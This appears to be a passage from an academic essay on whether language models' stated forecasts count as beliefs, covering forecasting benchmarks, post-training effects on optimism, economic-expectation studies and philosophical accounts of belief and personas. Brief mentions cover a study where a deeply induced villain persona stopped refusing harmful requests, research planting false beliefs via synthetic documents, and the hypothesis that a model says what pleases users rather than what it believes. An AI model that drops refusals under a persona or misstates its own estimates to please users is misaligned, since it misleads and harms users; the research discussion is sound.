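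The argument is weakest where it moves from tracking the world to having beliefs about it. ForecastBench has included questions about whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given month than its recent average. A short formula fitted to past counts could capture a regularity and do well on such questions, even for months that hadn't happened yet, but there is no more reason to attribute beliefs to it than to a printed table of base rates. In May 2026, AI systems matched the superforecasters on questions written from data, before any of them did so on market questions. One would expect that order if the systems' accuracy came mostly from learned regularities.

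In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he used to doubt that language models could compete with the best human forecasters but now thinks they are close. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in the matter. His explanation is that judgment matters less than he had thought, because a machine has time to base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies and detailed analysis. Preseen's agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If a person did this research, we would say it had led them to a belief. Human forecasters also rely on learned regularities, so a model's reliance on them counts against its having beliefs only if ours does too.

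The person differs from the riot formula in how much else depends on the number. Someone who believes the Democrats will win an election also has some idea of what would follow if they did. Alexander reports that the institute behind ForecastBench tested AI systems on conditional questions of this sort around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. This weakness could come from skill that is specific to one type of question, or from beliefs that are individually accurate but poorly connected.

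Poor accuracy isn't evidence that a model lacks beliefs either. A person who stopped reading the news in 2021 would still have beliefs, but many would be out of date, so the person would do worse on Daily Oracle every year.

The rise in accuracy is some evidence against the pattern reading, which holds that a model writes 0.7 because human text makes 0.7 likely at that point. This describes a base model well, but it fits less well once developers have trained the model on outcomes, because that training favors whichever number scores best, even if no commentator would have written it.

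## How provider and post-training shift a model's forecasts

Companies post-train models mostly for purposes other than accurate forecasting, such as making an assistant helpful and safe, and their methods differ. They also collect different text for pre-training. Either difference could lead two models to answer the same question differently, and a forecast that depends on who trained the model may seem unlikely to be a belief.

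### Sixty scenarios, each with two questions

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) contains 60 short scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a university student preparing for a final exam has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. Sixteen models from eight providers gave the probability that the student would pass, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and answered a separate prompt for the probability that the student would not pass. They answered each question five to ten times.

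The benchmark's score, called Skew, is

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

averaged over the scenarios. A model whose two answers always add up to 100 scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By that standard 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, from GLM-4.7-flash, made by the Chinese company Zhipu, at +16.6 down to Gemini 3.1 Pro at +4.2. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1, so knowing the provider isn't enough to predict even the sign.

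The scores are stable across languages. In a test of 17 models in six languages, the spread between models was 4.7 times the spread between languages, and Sonnet's score stayed between −7.7 and −9.1 in all six.

Fifteen other questions included the base rate, for example that a graduate program accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated figure, so the average offset was zero. The models can therefore follow the format and subtract from 100, and the nonzero scores appear only when they must estimate the probability themselves. The check is narrow because it mostly requires copying a number.

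Cho and Koshiyama also added one sentence of context to the scenarios and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the exam scenario, the favorable sentence was that the student had already answered several practice questions correctly. Favorable sentences raised the estimates by 13 to 15 points, and unfavorable ones lowered them by 7 to 10. The gap between estimates with favorable and unfavorable context was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Sonnet. A student who gets practice questions right is more likely to pass, so a good forecaster would also raise the estimate, but Cho and Koshiyama treat these shifts as susceptibility to framing.

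In the experiment, one sentence of context changed answers by roughly twice as much as the largest difference between models. The highest and lowest Skew are 24.3 points apart, but Skew adds up two answers, so that difference is about 12 points per answer.

### What the score can detect

The formula for Skew is the same as P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so swapping the two answers leaves the score unchanged.

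| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Outcome the model favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 45 | +15 | Success |
| 45 | 70 | +15 | Failure |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | Success |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | Failure |
| 72 | 20 | −8 | Success |

The last row shows GPT-5.4's actual answers about the exam. Cho and Koshiyama call this pair pessimistic, although the model gave passing more than three times the probability of not passing. A consistently optimistic model that always answered 90 and 10 would score zero.

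Skew detects pairs that add up to a total above or below 100, which is incoherent, but it can't show which way a model leans. A simpler explanation of a positive score is that the model gives a high number to whatever outcome the question names. PaLM 2, which tends to give low numbers, would have a Skew of about −14.

The separate answers are more informative. Cho and Koshiyama publish the averages of these answers for six models, from a smaller set of five runs. The last column below averages P(success) with 100 − P(failure), the same correction Yang and colleagues used for Yes and No.

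| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47% |

Three of the five supposedly optimistic models rated failure more likely than success. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about as pessimistic as Sonnet, the benchmark's most pessimistic model. The paper defines classical optimism as rating success above 50 and failure below 50, and pessimism as the reverse. None of the six models is optimistic by this definition, and Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro are pessimistic.

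Some of the paper's narrower claims hold up. Sonnet gave success a lower probability than the other five models did. GPT-5.4 mini gave both success and failure high probabilities, and Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that its score reflects this rather than "directional optimism". But they also say Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about failure, which assumes that the right answer averages 50. The scenarios are invented, so nobody knows how many of these students would pass.

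In another test, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its Skew of +10.0. But if both answers fell by that much, Skew would fall by about 7 points.

In a pilot with ten scenarios, seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, how strongly they would recommend the alternative. Six of the seven had negative scores, meaning that their two ratings added up to less than 100. Llama 3.3 70B's score was +13.1 for probabilities but −69.6 for recommendations. The paper interprets the negative scores as caution about acting. But Llama's two ratings added up to only about 30, so it was reluctant to recommend either course.

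Other studies have better evidence of optimism. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compared models' forecasts of stock returns with the actual returns and found the forecasts too high. *The Futures Too Bright* (Liu and Kirshner, 2024) found that GPT-4 was too positive about individual people's outcomes, but less so when the same data described something other than a person. Neither study shows whether the optimism came from pre-training or post-training.

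### Base models and the assistants made from them

To isolate the effect of post-training, Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with the assistants that developers had made from them. The table gives each model's Skew.

| Model | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 |
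| Llama 3.2 1B | −33.7 | +7.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −6.4 | +18.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.9 | +21.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −3.1 | +12.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.5 | +36.0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +8.0 | +5.2 |

After post-training, all five Qwen models moved down and all four Llama models moved up. Most of the shifts are far too large to be noise, so post-training clearly changes the answers. The evidence that each family has its own direction is weaker than nine independent pairs would provide, because models in one family share much of their training. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's developers gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness.

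Post-training reduced bias in only three of the five Qwen pairs, although the paper says it "compresses bias on all five pairs". In the other two, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, the assistant's bias was further from zero than the base model's. Across all 11 pairs, post-training made the answers more coherent in five and less coherent in six.

The base models' scores should be read with caution because software could read only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models and 11% of those from Mistral's. Skew also doesn't show direction. The sum of Llama 3.1 70B's paired answers rose from about 97 in the base model to about 112 in the assistant, but that doesn't show whether the assistant forecasts more success than the base model did.

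*SoundnessBench* (2026) made a similar comparison on a task with expert judgments to check against, asking the base and assistant versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to judge the soundness of 327 research proposals. The base model correctly identified 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the sound ones, and the assistant identified 19.2% and 92.8%. The tilt toward approval evidently predates post-training. Under harsher instructions, the base model identified 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the sound ones, a far larger change than post-training had produced.

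*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that post-training can disrupt calibration partly because most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing. The paper also cites a finding that assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user. This fits the character reading, since the confidence depends on who is supposed to be speaking. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrasing than its base model.

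How post-training changes a model's forecasts depends on what it rewards. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on about 2,100 forecasting questions. The model's average calibration gap fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it submitted forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also rewarded a model according to real outcomes, and the trained model was more accurate than a much larger one without that training. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024) found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more averse to risk. A moderate amount of this training improved their investment forecasts, but more made the forecasts overly cautious.

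### When the difference is missing news

Two companies' models can also give different forecasts because they were trained on different text. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared forecasts from the American GPT-4.1 and the Chinese DeepSeek R1 for nearly 5,000 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Each model forecast the share price and earnings per share at the end of 2024, about six months after its training text ended. GPT-4.1's price forecasts averaged 2.4 yuan higher, or about 12.5% of the average share price. Its errors were also larger than DeepSeek's, by 12% for prices and 68% for earnings. However, all the forecasts were for the same date, so an unexpected market-wide move could have determined which model looked more accurate.

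Cao and colleagues then gave both models summaries of two years of Chinese news about each company. The gap disappeared, mainly because GPT-4.1 became less optimistic. The models also showed no gap for invented companies with Chinese-sounding names. If training had given them different attitudes toward Chinese companies, the gap should have appeared for these companies too. When American media had missed good news about a company, GPT-4.1 was the more pessimistic of the two models.

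These tests make missing information a convincing explanation for the gap. Cao and colleagues also argue that the news was absent from GPT-4.1's training text. They reason that if the model had learned the news poorly, that memory would have competed with the summaries and part of the gap would have remained. This argument is weaker, because news in a prompt could easily outweigh whatever a model half remembers.

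### Human errors in a model's economic expectations

The idea that models take on expectations from text had an early test in economics. Bybee (2023), in *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, gave GPT-3.5 headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, 300 for each month from 1984 to 2021. For each headline, the model answered whether the news would increase or decrease the S&P 500 stock index, or whether it was uncertain. It did the same for 13 economic measures, such as consumer prices. Bybee turned each period's answers into an index,

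(increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases)

so a month with 45 increases, 81 decreases and 174 uncertain answers would score −36/126, or about −0.29.

Over three-month windows, the stock index had a correlation of 0.59 with a survey of chief financial officers and 0.35 with a survey of individual investors. In earlier research, human surveys of this kind had an average correlation of 0.43 with one another. GPT-3.5's forecasts also had the same errors as the investors'. They tended to be more optimistic after stocks had risen, and greater optimism tended to be followed by lower returns.

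Bybee also reports that the model, like professional forecasters, reacts too little to news, but the evidence for this is less direct. The model's answers predicted the professionals' errors, which suggests that the professionals had not made full use of the news. It doesn't show that the model underreacted too.

The headlines may account for some of the match. Newspapers reflect the mood of the day, so a model that only reproduced that mood would still match surveys of people reading the same papers. Bybee acknowledges that the errors could come from either the model or the news. Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, proposes giving the model irrelevant headlines, such as celebrity gossip, to measure its forecasts without economic news. In Chicago Booth's *In its expectations economy AI is surprisingly human*, Bybee uses the model's explanations to identify one mistake. GPT-3.5 treated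 good news about profits as a reason for stocks to rise later, when prices should already reflect it.

Another concern is leakage, where a model has already seen the outcomes in its training data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that models recalled economic figures from before their cutoffs almost word for word, even when told not to. But knowing the outcomes should have made GPT-3.5 more accurate, and instead it made the same errors as investors. Bybee also tested the model on headlines from after its cutoff, and the correlation with the investor survey was 0.46 over 79 weeks. That result is reassuring, though it covers only one stretch of market history.

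Later work has mostly confirmed the match with survey averages. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with Google's Gemma 2 9B and got broadly similar results for 13 of 14 measures. The exception was the interest rate on short-term government debt, which the model predicted would rise during the 2008 crisis, while professionals expected it to fall.

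The resemblance is much weaker for individuals. Rillo (2025), in *Representative Agents in Disguise*, had models play respondents to a New York Federal Reserve survey. The models' average answers followed the survey's, but the simulated people changed their views together, whereas real people differ persistently, with some staying gloomy month after month. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similarly weak match between individuals in a British survey and their simulated counterparts. GPT's answers were also closer to the official inflation statistics than people's were, so models don't reproduce every human error.

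More capable models may no longer make some of these errors. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models ten classic questions that expose mistakes in people's beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and the later Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. But the questions come from well-known psychology experiments, so the models' training data may have included the answers. Balsinde (2026), summarizing a talk by the finance researcher Clifton Green, reports that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro still largely showed optimism, overconfidence and a tendency to extend recent trends, despite their knowledge of the research on these biases.

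### Can a trained-in answer be a belief?

Suppose a company revises its post-training without teaching the model anything new about students or exams, and the assistant's forecast that a student will pass an exam rises from 60% to 70%. A belief is supposed to depend on its subject, so a forecast that changes with the company's preferences looks more like company policy than like something the model believes.

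The usual reply is that outside influences shape human beliefs too. Children of anxious parents may grow up expecting accidents, and economists from different graduate schools may forecast different inflation rates, but we still call these expectations beliefs. If outside influence ruled out belief, very few people would have any. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, regularly asks the same questions about students that people ask about language models, including how we know that students have beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as criteria for belief in a model, and none of the four concerns where the belief came from.

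The comparison with teaching is imperfect. Teachers usually give reasons, and a student can decide not to trust a source. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes training models on artificial documents that assert false claims. The documents' apparent credibility had little effect on whether the models adopted the claims. Consistency and directness mattered more. Repetition sways people too, but most would trust an encyclopedia over an anonymous flyer.

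Training can also change what someone says without changing what they believe. A new sales clerk may learn to tell customers that a delivery will "probably" come tomorrow while expecting it next week. Post-training could do the same to a model's stated forecasts. So the reply from upbringing shows that a trained-in answer can be a belief, but not that any particular answer is one.

The tendency to give pairs of answers that add up to 112 looks like a habit of speech, because it appears across dozens of unrelated scenarios and disappears when the prompt supplies the number. GPT-4.1's optimism about Chinese companies is more like the view of an investor who reads only American newspapers, since it went away when the model received the missing news. Training on resolved questions is closer to learning from experience, because events determine which forecasts earn the reward, even though the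 company chooses what the reward is.

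## What would make a stated forecast a belief

Suppose that in June a model gives a 30% chance that dockworkers at a large port will strike before October. Whether it believes this depends on facts about the model and on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about the second. Some identify beliefs by what a system does, others by its internal states or the functions of those states. Each approach calls for different evidence about whether the model believes its forecast.

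### Predicting text and keeping track of the world

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has given a well-known warning against talk of belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* reports his view that a language model on its own has no real knowledge, since everything it does comes down to "sequence prediction". On this view, a model that answers "30%" to a question about a strike is producing likely text, not stating a belief.

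In *Standards*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein reply that the argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Training rewards a model for predicting text, but the model may do that partly by keeping track of what is true. Similarly, evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we ended up with true beliefs about many things because they helped with that.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a case where this seems to have happened. Researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activations. The probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations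 to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. Goldstein and Levinstein also mention less favorable evidence that the model may pick its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

The Othello model only predicts text, and it keeps track of a board to do so. "It only follows text patterns" describes what a model learned from and what it produces, but not how it gets from one to the other. The 30% could therefore come from patterns in text and also be a belief, if learning those patterns gave the model some grasp of unions and wage talks. The Othello result doesn't show whether that happened.

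A sceptic can make a narrower claim, that the model gives about 30% for any threatened strike because articles about strikes tend to contain such figures. If true, this would count against the model having a belief about this particular strike. Adding to the prompt that 95% of the union's members have voted to walk out would test the claim. If the model still gives 30%, the sceptic is probably right.

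Some philosophers doubt that the answer means anything. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words need the right kind of intentions behind them, which models can't plausibly have. Readers can still learn from the output, so a shipping manager might plan sensibly around a 30% forecast that strictly means nothing. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, start from the milder view that a model may be like a printing press, with even its new sentences inheriting their meaning from human text. The 30% would then mean what it appears to mean without anyone believing it. But they point out that models can also invent a name for a new thing and refer to it, which is hard to explain as inheritance but would make sense if the models had beliefs and intentions.

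### From answering to believing

People readily say that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a restaurant. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take such descriptions literally in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), a defense of AI cognition. They argue that a system that answers questions knows things, and that it must have beliefs to know things. For each thing that models supposedly lack, such as a body, justification for their claims or the capacity for pleasure, they argue either that models have it or that belief doesn't require it.

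Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain why a model's answers alone don't show that it knows anything. People can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the dictionary and the snow only carry information and don't know anything. Cappelen and Dever could correctly reply that snow doesn't answer questions, but their argument would then depend on what makes a model's replies real answers.

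The argument from knowledge to belief also fits forecasts less well than facts. Nobody knows in June whether the dockworkers will strike, so we can't infer a belief from knowledge of the outcome. We could instead infer belief from the statement itself, but only if it is sincere. A clerk who promises every customer a delivery tomorrow is also stating a forecast, and may not believe it. If a model gives a worried importer and a union organizer the same 30% chance of a strike, even though they would like to hear different numbers, that might be evidence of sincerity.

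### A line spoken in a role

Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds later described language models as playing roles, which makes it possible to talk about beliefs without attributing them to the model. An actor may announce that a strike is certain because the union leader he plays believes it, and have no opinion of his own. On this view, the model answers 30% because that suits the role of a helpful assistant. The same model could answer 90% as a militant organizer and 5% as the port's press officer, and it would be odd to pick one of these as what it really thinks.

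The comparison with an actor weakens when one role is the default. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that post-training makes the assistant much more stable than a character in a story, and that some roles are only superficial. They cite a study in which an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, but a model did not refuse them when researchers had induced the character more deeply. The first model evidently still acted on the assistant's values while speaking as Voldemort.

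A researcher could test whether the 30% is more than an answer given in a role by asking the model for its own view after a role ends. Suppose the model plays the organizer, says 90%, and is then asked what it thinks itself. A return to about 30% would suggest that the model holds that forecast in a way it doesn't hold the 90%. If its answer is always close to the last character's, the 30% was probably also just part of a role.

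### The beliefs that best predict behavior

Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behavior well enough, whatever is going on inside. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to language models. Beckmann and Butlin summarize their method as looking for a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires that accurately predicts a model's behavior.

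We have to attribute beliefs and desires to a model together, because neither predicts its choices alone. Suppose a model books cargo space for a client. A strike at the port would cost the client $100,000, and the model can avoid that risk by paying to use another port. If it believes a strike has a 30% chance and wants only to save the client money, it should pay up to $30,000. If it pays up to $45,000, it may believe the chance is 45%, or it may believe the chance is 30% but treat a strike as if it cost $150,000. One choice can't show which explanation is right, but many choices with different stakes could.

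Goldstein and Lederman suggest that a model in a conversation mostly wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and otherwise pursues whatever goals the prompt gives it. If a model with those desires believed an event had a 30% chance of happening, we would expect it to say 30%. But its stated forecast is evidence of that belief only if something else shows that the model is honest.

Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs. A small change in a prompt can greatly alter a model's behavior, so the behavior is hard to predict from any fixed set of beliefs. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own beliefs, or a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe. If the second reply is right, a model could have beliefs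 about the future, but its stated forecasts would be a poor guide to them.

Agents that write software strengthen the interpretationist's case. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and it is natural to explain this by what they believe about the code. Goldstein and Levinstein caution that the user sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and several layers of training and instructions influence its behavior in conflicting ways.

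Some philosophers would object to interpretationism even if models' behavior were completely consistent. A table with a stored reply to every possible prompt could behave exactly like a believer, yet looking up a reply hardly seems like believing it. No real computer could hold such a table, but the objection has some force against a model that has memorized what to say about common types of event.

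### A state inside the model

For those who find that objection convincing, a belief must be an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing behavior. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorization and look-up can't explain everything models do, and that representations drive some of their behavior. On Yetman's account, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it carries information about that feature, the system can use the information, and using it makes the system's behavior robust, with the state itself playing a causal part. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink used to print it as well as about the streets, but it represents only the streets to someone navigating with it. Yetman takes no position on whether any of a model's representations are beliefs.

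Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that would make an internal state belief-like. The conditions apply once researchers have found a candidate state and a way of reading it, such as a probe. The last column applies each condition to the strike.

| Condition | What it requires | For the 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings are mostly right where the model should know the truth | No test on the strike itself until October |
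| Coherence | Readings follow the rules of logic and probability and survive rewording | 70% for "no strike", and still 30% for "the dockworkers will walk out" |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading works across subjects | A method developed on geography also works on labor disputes |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Changing the state changes the 30% and any advice based on it |

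All four conditions are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models, because people don't have it either. They also don't claim that current models meet the conditions. If no internal state meets them, they think talk of a model's beliefs would be much less useful.

Meeting each condition separately is not enough, because an internal state that tracks something other than truth can meet them too. On a list of settled facts, "true" and "believed by most Westerners" will apply to nearly the same sentences. The problem is worse for forecasts. A state that represents what commentators expect could be fairly accurate, coherent and uniform, and the model could use it to write its answers. The model would then have a belief about commentators, but not necessarily about the strike. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases where a well-informed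 forecaster should disagree with the commentators, such as a film that they all overrate.

The conditions may also be too strict. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience, and a model could keep track of strikes and capital cities in quite different ways. They also accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations. People have long explained one another's behavior by their beliefs without looking inside anyone's head. Researchers have practical reasons to look inside models, since they can read and edit every activation, and a model's behavior provides less evidence of belief than a person's.

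### Truth as the standard

A state can represent the world without being a belief. It is a mistake to believe you are head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that belief differs from other such states because its standard of correctness is truth.

They argue that a base model has no beliefs by this standard. Pre-training shapes its internal states to predict text, so a state that helps with this serves its purpose even if it misrepresents the world. If newspapers habitually gave threatened strikes a 30% chance although nine in ten went ahead, a base model that wrote 30% would be doing what it was trained to do. A standard of truth can come from post-training that rewards truthful answers, from a camera that connects the model to its surroundings, or from training text selected because it was true.

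Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution is a problem for the argument about base models. Natural selection favored true beliefs only because they helped our ancestors reproduce, yet truth is still the standard for our beliefs. It is not obvious why truth couldn't become the standard for a base model in the same way, by being useful for predicting text.

Hofweber and colleagues themselves question whether human feedback connects a model to the truth, because raters reward what they believe to be true. The connection is even weaker for forecasts, because a rater who reads the 30% in June can judge whether it sounds sensible but can't know whether there will be a strike. Training on resolved outcomes doesn't have this problem. On this account, whether a model's 30% is a belief depends on how the model was trained, so two models could give the same answer when only one of them believes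 it.

Aiming at truth also gives a model a reason to be coherent. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.3 to a dockworkers' strike and 0.5 to no strike. The squared errors add up to 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 if the dockworkers strike and 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 if they don't. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 would have had a lower total either way, 0.72 or 0.32. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower error whatever happens. A base model has no such reason to be coherent, because the people who wrote its training text disagree with one another, and imitating them well may mean being incoherent. An assistant has been through both kinds of training, so its incoherent answers could be failures of reasoning or successful imitation.

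It also matters whether the model would have a credence of 30% in a strike, meaning that it believes only to that degree that a strike will happen, or would believe outright that the chance is 30%. The credence and the chance can differ. If the union's leaders have already decided in secret, the chance is arguably 0 or 1, but an outsider can still reasonably have a credence of 30%.

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p by its token probabilities after the question "Is it the case that p?":

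credence in p = A / (A + D)

where A is the total probability of all the ways of saying yes and D is the total for all the ways of saying no. If A is 0.03 and D is 0.87, with the rest going to refusals and the like, the credence is 0.03 / 0.90, or about 3%. The same model could easily state 30% when asked for a probability. By the definition, it would be nearly certain that there will be no strike while putting the chance of one at 30%. A better conclusion is that the formula doesn't measure credence in such cases because, as noted earlier, a model's probability of answering yes or no is not its forecast of the event. The formula is more plausible for settled questions, where a model that hesitates between yes and no may really be unsure.

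### Before there is a truth to check

In October it will be clear whether there was a strike, but neither outcome would show that 30% was wrong. The outcome also wouldn't show whether the model believed its forecast in June, because a strike in September can't change what the model believed earlier.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore exclude future events from tests of accuracy, along with much of economics and philosophy. One of their examples is the claim that AI will surpass human intelligence within the next decade. They regret this exclusion because people would especially like to know what models think about these questions. A long record of resolved forecasts helps somewhat, since it can show whether the model is calibrated, but a habit could produce the same record, as with the base rates discussed earlier.

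Interpreters of an unknown language face a similar problem, and the philosopher Donald Davidson advised them to assume that the speaker is right about most things. They can then start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and move on to harder ones. Researchers could likewise find out how a model represents settled facts and then apply the same method to its forecast of the strike. This works only if uniformity holds, meaning that the model represents facts and forecasts in the same way. It may not hold, since a model could recall that Paris is in France but estimate the chance of a strike quite differently. In the meantime, researchers can still check the forecast for coherence.

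Forecasts also face an objection about causes. On some theories, a state represents a thing only if the thing helps cause it, and a strike in September can't cause a forecast in June. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar worry with the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so the barometer can represent a storm that hasn't arrived. Stalled wage talks could similarly lead to both a strike and, through news reports, the model's 30% forecast. Human forecasts are connected to the future in the same way. The example removes an objection to representing the future, but it doesn't show that a forecast is a belief, because a barometer has the same kind of connection to the future and has no beliefs.

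These difficulties all apply to people too. We can tell whether a shipping manager believes an October strike is possible by checking whether she has booked space at another port, without waiting to see if the strike happens.

### Who would hold the belief?

A single model takes part in many conversations at once, and its forecast for the same event might be 30% in one and 80% in another. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers doesn't think the model itself, meaning its design and trained weights, holds the beliefs, though it is the obvious candidate. His reasons are that a model is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently across contexts.

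Suppose the assistant gives the strike a 30% chance, and in another conversation a persona that expects society to collapse gives it 80%. If both forecasts are beliefs of the model, the model holds incompatible views of the same strike, and knowing them doesn't help anyone predict what it will say next. If each persona has its own belief, the personas disagree as two people might, and anyone who knows which persona is active can predict the answer. Contradictory answers from two personas are therefore evidence against the model having a belief about the strike, but not against either persona having one.

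This defense can be overused. If every answer had its own believer, no system could contradict itself, and attributing beliefs to it would explain nothing. Goldstein and Lederman rule out dividing a system into believers this finely. A persona is a plausible believer only if it is recognizable across conversations and its answers fit together. If the assistant persona says 30% in one conversation and 60% in another after reading the same text, attributing the answers to different personas does not resolve the inconsistency.

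Some evidence suggests that personas are more than a convenient label. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which models played 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In Google's Gemma 2 27B, four dimensions accounted for 70% of the differences between the roles' average activations. In their own experiment, Beckmann and Butlin used a conversation that had led a model to claim to be conscious. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they shifted the stored activations from its earlier replies slightly toward the assistant persona, it called itself a "language model" all ten times. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that Beckmann and Butlin regard the evidence as preliminary and don't claim to have settled who the holder of any belief is. Their persona views require personas with fairly clear boundaries, but a model's possible characters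 might blend into one another.

Another candidate for the holder of the belief is a virtual instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation. It need not run on a single machine, since a provider can process one reply in New York and the next in Texas. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are talking to something tied to the thread of a conversation, and that it has at least "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are real beliefs.

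Chalmers holds that the thread continues even if the provider switches to a different model halfway through, but Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a model writes, it draws on internal states from all the earlier text, which can contain more information than the text itself. When Claude was asked to rhyme with "grab it", for example, it activated the idea of a rabbit before writing the line that ended with "rabbit". A replacement model gets only the transcript and must build its own internal states from it. The transcript would include the 30% forecast, but the new states might contain no trace of the considerations behind it. If so, it seems wrong to say that the belief survived the switch.

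A persona can also change within a conversation. Suppose the assistant forecasts 30%, the discussion turns to the hollowness of modern life, and an hour later it forecasts 80%, although nobody has mentioned the port in between. We could say that one instance held both beliefs and changed its mind for no good reason, or that two personas held one belief each and neither changed its mind. Beckmann and Butlin think both descriptions are defensible. They compare the first to the case of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People usually consider him the same person afterward, partly because he kept his memories, and the later persona also has access to everything in the conversation.

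Beckmann and Butlin also consider a persona that exists across conversations, so that every instance of the assistant running on one model belongs to the same mind. Suppose one user tells the assistant that the union has settled, and another that talks have collapsed. The assistant puts the chance of a strike at 5% for the first user and 70% for the second. Both answers are sensible, but a single mind would hold them at the same time. They compare this to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a person's new belief replaces the old one, while neither instance has access to the other's conversation. It seems simpler to say that each instance has its own belief about the strike, and that the instances share a way of forming beliefs.

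## Whether a model's forecasts fit together and respond to evidence

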